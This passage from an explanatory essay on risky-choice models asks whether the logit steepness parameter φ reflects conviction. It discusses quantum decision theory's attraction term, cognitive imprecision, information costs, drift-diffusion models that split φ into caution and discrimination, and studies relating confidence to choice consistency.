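The contrarian group's average of 0.49 combines very different choice probabilities, so it doesn't show that the group chose at random. The model predicts that this group chooses the popular option 22 percent of the time when the majority is 60 percent, and 76 percent of the time when it is 90 percent. Both are clear tendencies, and neither produces a 50 percent reversal rate. If all majority sizes from 50 to 100 percent are equally common, calculating the reversal rate at each size and then averaging gives about 0.23 for the other group and 0.36 for the contrarian group. The contrarian group is still less consistent, but the gap is much smaller than in the published figures. Counting each person's changed answers would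 be a better test, since both sessions used the same questions.

### A rival model with an attraction term

Kovalenko and colleagues favour another model, quantum decision theory, over logit prospect theory. It borrows mathematics from quantum physics but does not assume that anything in the brain is a quantum device. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = f + min(f, 1 − f)·tanh(c·(U(A) − U(B))),

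where f is the probability from logit prospect theory. The added part is the attraction term, which represents subconscious influences on the choice. U is a second utility function that falls steeply for large losses, and c sets how strongly it matters. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the term can never push the probability below 0 or above 1. If f is 0.675, for example, it can move the probability anywhere between 0.35 and 1.

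The attraction term is negligible for most of the gambles and matters mainly when large losses are possible. For the group as a whole, it improved the fit by more than two extra parameters would by chance. When the researchers used each person's first session to predict the second, the term improved the log-likelihood for two thirds of the participants. It raised the average share of correct predictions from 73 to 74 percent, about one more correct prediction out of 91.

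The new term also raises φ, from 0.41 to 0.50 in the majoritarian group and from 0.08 to 0.11 in the contrarian group. The participants' choices are the same in both models, so the increase does not show that anyone gained conviction. Most of it disappears after adjusting for stakes, because the exponents are lower in the new model. At stakes of 50, the stake-adjusted steepness rises only from 6.9 to 7.1 in the majoritarian group and from 2.3 to 2.5 in the contrarian group.

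### What the noise might be

In their literature survey, Kovalenko and colleagues describe a common view that people have a definite preference but make mistakes in evaluating the options or carrying out the choice. On this view, a high φ shows care or skill. *Greater decision-making competence is associated with greater expected-value sensitivity* offers some support. In 18 hypothetical choices between a gamble and a sure amount, more competent decision makers were more likely to pick the option with the higher expected value, but did not take more risks overall.

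However, this measure counts risk aversion as inconsistency. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 and no probability weighting assigns a utility of 5 to an even chance of winning 100 and a utility of 6.3 to a sure 40. If this person always takes the sure 40, they follow their own values but score zero on that question, because the gamble pays 50 on average.

People may also choose for reasons the researcher cannot see, such as a change in mood or the effect of earlier questions on how they see the current one. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested the effect of earlier questions by repeating sets of gambles in either the same order or a different one. Matching the order did not make answers more consistent, so earlier questions explain little of the noise.

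Kovalenko and colleagues regard choice as inherently random and suggest that some randomness is useful, because a person who occasionally tries an option that looks worse may discover that it has improved or learn more about their own tastes. If so, a low φ would not reflect a mistake or a lack of conviction.

A person's choices can also look noisy because the fitted model has their values wrong. Suppose someone answers many different questions and always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. In every question, the model values one option 2.44 units above the other, but in a fifth of the questions it gives the higher value to the option the person rejects. The person then appears to choose the better option 80 percent of the time, and the estimate of φ is ln(4)/2.44, or 0.57. With the right values, the fit would keep improving as φ increased, so φ would have no finite estimate.

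### Strength of preference belongs to a choice

The idea closest to conviction is strength of preference. *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference* (Cavagnaro and Regenwetter, 2023) starts from the premise that people are more likely to choose an option the more strongly they prefer it. In the logit rule, strength of preference corresponds to the value difference D, or to the log-odds φD. A person's steepness φ is the same for every question, so it cannot describe how sure they are about any one of them. Someone with a high φ can still be almost indifferent between two options of similar value.

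Cavagnaro and Regenwetter also warn against relying on the logit formula, which they consider a convenience rather than a psychological theory. Their example has three promotions from computer shops: a 10 percent chance of $100, a 50 percent chance of $40 and a sure $25. One hypothetical buyer is risk seeking and another is risk averse, yet both prefer the sure $25 to the 50 percent chance, and the 50 percent chance to the 10 percent chance. Their three pairwise preferences also have the same order of strength, with the preference for the $25 over the 10 percent chance the strongest.

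If we assume only that stronger preferences make choices more likely, we cannot tell which of these buyers is risk averse, because their choice probabilities have the same order. We could tell them apart with a logit or probit model, but only by relying on the exact shape of its curve. Doubling φ also leaves the order of the choice probabilities unchanged, so its size has no meaning without a specific curve and scale of value.

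### Imprecision can change tastes as well as consistency

*Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) proposes that people perceive amounts and probabilities imprecisely, even when the numbers are on the screen. Someone with an imprecise impression of a probability does best, on average, to adjust it towards the values typical in the experiment. If the typical probability is 50 percent and the person moves 30 percent of the way towards it, they treat a 10 percent chance as 22 percent and a 90 percent chance as 78 percent. This resembles the overweighting and underweighting in prospect theory, but it is a response to imprecision, not a taste for or against risk.

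Khaw and colleagues tested the idea by asking 28 people to bid for the same lotteries many times. Their best model included noise in the perception of the probability, the prize and the possible bids. It accounted for both the average bids and their variation. Because participants priced lotteries rather than choosing between them, the study provides no direct estimate of φ.

If this account is right, φ and the weighting function are not separate traits, because less precise perception would make choices less consistent and also flatten the weighting function. The contrarian group shows this combination, with a φ of 0.08 and a γ of 0.40. But pooling people with different tastes can produce the same pattern, so the group estimates are consistent with both explanations.

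### Time and the cost of information

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret 1/φ, the noise parameter in the logit rule, as the cost of processing one unit of information in the time available. They cite Matějka and McKay's result that the logit formula arises when a person decides optimally how much information to acquire at such a cost. A high φ then means that this cost is low, perhaps because the person has plenty of time or the options are easy to read.

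One of their examples shows that consistent choices don't require a strong preference. A person chooses between QR codes, each a grid of 441 black or white squares, and receives one euro for every black square. With only a few seconds, they can check just a handful of squares and will often choose the code with fewer black ones. With unlimited time, they can count every square and will always take a code with 248 black squares over one with 247. Their choices are then perfectly consistent, even though the better code pays only one euro more and they hardly care which one they get.

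This also explains why consistency indicates strength of preference only when choices contain some noise. A person who knows all the values always picks the best option, whether it is better by one euro or by a hundred. A person with incomplete information makes fewer mistakes when the gap is large, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap.

### Evidence accumulation splits φ into two parts

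Models of evidence accumulation describe how such information might build up during a decision. In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about which of two options is better and stops when the evidence favours one strongly enough.

Let X be the balance of evidence, starting at zero. The person chooses A when X reaches an upper bound a, and B when X reaches −a. On average, X drifts by kD per second, where D is the value difference and k is the rate at which value turns into evidence. Random noise adds a variance of 1 per second to X.

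The logit rule follows from a quantity whose expected value stays constant while the person deliberates:

M = exp(−2kD·X).

In a short time t, the change in X is normally distributed with mean kD·t and variance t. The drift multiplies the expected value of M by exp(−2k²D²t), and the noise multiplies it by exp(2k²D²t), so the two effects cancel. Since M starts at 1, its expected value must also be 1 when the person decides. At that moment X is either a, with probability P(A), or −a, so

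P(A)·exp(−2akD) + (1 − P(A))·exp(2akD) = 1.

Solving for P(A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2akD)).

This is the logit rule with

φ = 2ak.

The steepness φ is therefore a product of caution, a, and discrimination, k. A person can have a high φ because they quickly notice which option they value more, or because they wait for a lot of evidence before deciding, which looks more like caution than conviction.

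*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) similarly shows that the utility revealed by choice frequencies is a "neural utility" multiplied by the threshold for accepting an option. The factor of 2 is missing because each option has its own noise in that paper's model, which doubles the variance of the difference.

Choices alone cannot separate caution from discrimination, but response times can. Suppose two people face the choice with a value difference of 2.44, and both have a φ of 0.30:

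| | Caution a | Discrimination k | φ = 2ak | Probability of gambling | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious person | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.675 | 2.2 seconds |
| Quick person | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.675 | 0.5 seconds |

The average time is a·(2P(A) − 1)/(kD). The two people choose identically, but the cautious one takes four times as long. Times recorded in an experiment would also include reading the question and pressing a key, which a researcher would have to allow for.

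Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, prove that the choice probabilities and the full distribution of response times determine the drift and the bound uniquely, once the noise has a fixed size. When the bounds are constant, the drift is

kD = √[(2P(A) − 1)·ln(P(A)/P(B)) / (2T)],

where T is the average decision time. Inserting the times from the table gives drifts of 0.244 and 0.488, and dividing by 2.44 recovers the two values of k.

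Their theory also allows the bounds to move closer together over time, which would mean that people accept weaker evidence the longer they deliberate. The log-odds at time t are then twice the drift times the bound at that time. Slow answers would therefore be less consistent than fast ones, and an estimate of φ from choices alone would combine both kinds.

More detailed models of deliberation face the same difficulty, because giving a parameter a psychological name does not mean that choices can measure it. In *Decision Field Theory*, Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2022) examined a model with parameters for memory, competition between options and the length of deliberation. With only two options, it makes the same predictions as a type of probit model. In some versions, final choices cannot identify the psychological parameters at all.

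### Are confident choices more consistent?

The best-known evidence on confidence comes from choices between foods rather than gambles. In 2013, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues found that people's choices matched their own value ratings more closely when they felt more confident, so the logistic curve was steeper. *Evidence or Confidence* replicates this with pooled data from several studies in which people rated items and then chose between them. The average slope was 6.6 for low-confidence choices and 15.0 for high-confidence choices.

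Confident choices were also faster than less confident ones at the same difference in value, by about half a second when that difference was small. In the accumulation model, greater caution would make choices more consistent but slower. Choices that are both faster and more consistent therefore suggest better discrimination, or clearer evidence on that occasion.

The slopes could differ even if φ was no higher when people felt confident. Suppose the noise always has the same standard deviation, and one option's true advantage equals that standard deviation. A person feels confident if the advantage they perceive, for either option, exceeds one standard deviation. They will choose the better option 96 percent of the time when confident and 72 percent when not. Confidence here depends on the noise in each choice, so sorting the choices by confidence produces two different curves from the same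 φ.

In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, participants rated items twice before choosing between them. They chose less consistently when their two ratings of the same item differed more, even after allowing for the difference in value between the items. But this variability did not affect how confident they said they were. Their confidence was instead related to how much attention they gave the options. Uncertain valuations can therefore lower the steepness without making people feel less sure.

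### Evidence from gambles

da Silva Castanheira, Fleming and Otto (2021), in *Confidence in risky value-based choice*, brought confidence ratings into a prospect-theory experiment. Online participants chose between a sure $1 and a 50 or 90 percent chance of a larger amount. After each choice, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that it was the best one. The researchers used a first round of choices to fit a logit model with a power value function and a simple form of probability weighting, then tailored the amounts in a second round to each person.

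Confidence rose by about 0.4 points per standard deviation of the value difference, and it was also higher for faster answers. Both results fit the idea that people feel surer when the log-odds φD are larger.

But people were about one point less confident after choosing the gamble than after choosing the sure dollar, even when the value advantage was the same. The logit rule cannot explain this difference, because it predicts equal consistency whenever the value advantage is equal. By the study's estimates, the gamble's advantage would have to be about three standard deviations larger for confidence to be equal. The gap remained after the researchers excluded participants who mostly chose the sure dollar in the second round. However, they had already screened out 109 of the 300 volunteers as too risk averse for the task, so the result may not hold for very cautious people.

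Shubatt and Yang found, partly using gambles, that hard trade-offs make people both less consistent and less sure. This also links confidence to consistency, but they compared questions rather than people, so it does not show that people with a higher φ are more confident in general.

Researchers who study cognitive uncertainty ask people how unsure they are about their own valuation of a lottery. According to Khaw and colleagues, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber found that people who were less sure gave valuations further from the expected value. Presenting the probabilities less clearly had the same effect. Ryan Oprea and Ferdinand Vieider found the opposite effect when people could watch several draws from a lottery before valuing it. The main results of these experiments concern the average valuation rather than φ. They suggest that uncertainty affects the parameters that researchers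 usually interpret as tastes.

### Repeated choices can become firmer without following value

Experiments by Spicer and colleagues suggest that people can settle on firm answers without following their fitted values more closely. If φ measured conviction, the two should go together. In the first experiment, 155 people answered 47 questions about gambles four times each, and any two answers to the same question agreed 80.7 percent of the time. In the second, 28 people answered 72 questions 12 times each over three sessions, with 76.0 percent agreement. In both experiments, answers became more consistent with practice.

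In the first experiment, however, people became less likely to choose the gamble with the higher expected value. The fit of an expected utility model that allowed for individual attitudes to money did not clearly improve or worsen as the experiment went on. Instead, people increasingly followed a simple rule of choosing the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. About 78 percent of participants shifted toward this rule.

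Someone who follows this rule will give the same answer every time and may feel quite sure of it, while ignoring how much smaller the chance is and what the other outcomes are worth. For some sets of gambles, prospect theory can reproduce these answers with suitable values of α, γ and δ, and the estimate of φ will be high. Where no such values exist, the same firm answers will produce a low φ.

Helzner gives a related reason not to treat a high φ as a sign of good decisions. In Helzner's model, the sensitivity parameter measures how closely choices conform to expected utility, which many decision theorists accept as a standard of rational choice. Prospect theory describes what people do, including their mistakes, so if it replaced expected utility, the parameter would measure how well a model fits behaviour. A person who reliably overweights small probabilities could then have a very high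 φ, but their consistency would not make the overweighting more reasonable.

None of these gamble experiments tests whether people with a higher φ are generally more confident. A researcher could test this by asking the same questions twice, recording confidence and response times, and comparing people's stake-adjusted steepness with their confidence on equally difficult questions. However, people use rating scales differently, so one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 6. The researcher could avoid that problem by checking whether the same person changes fewer answers on the questions they feel sure about, but this would test conviction about particular choices rather than φ.
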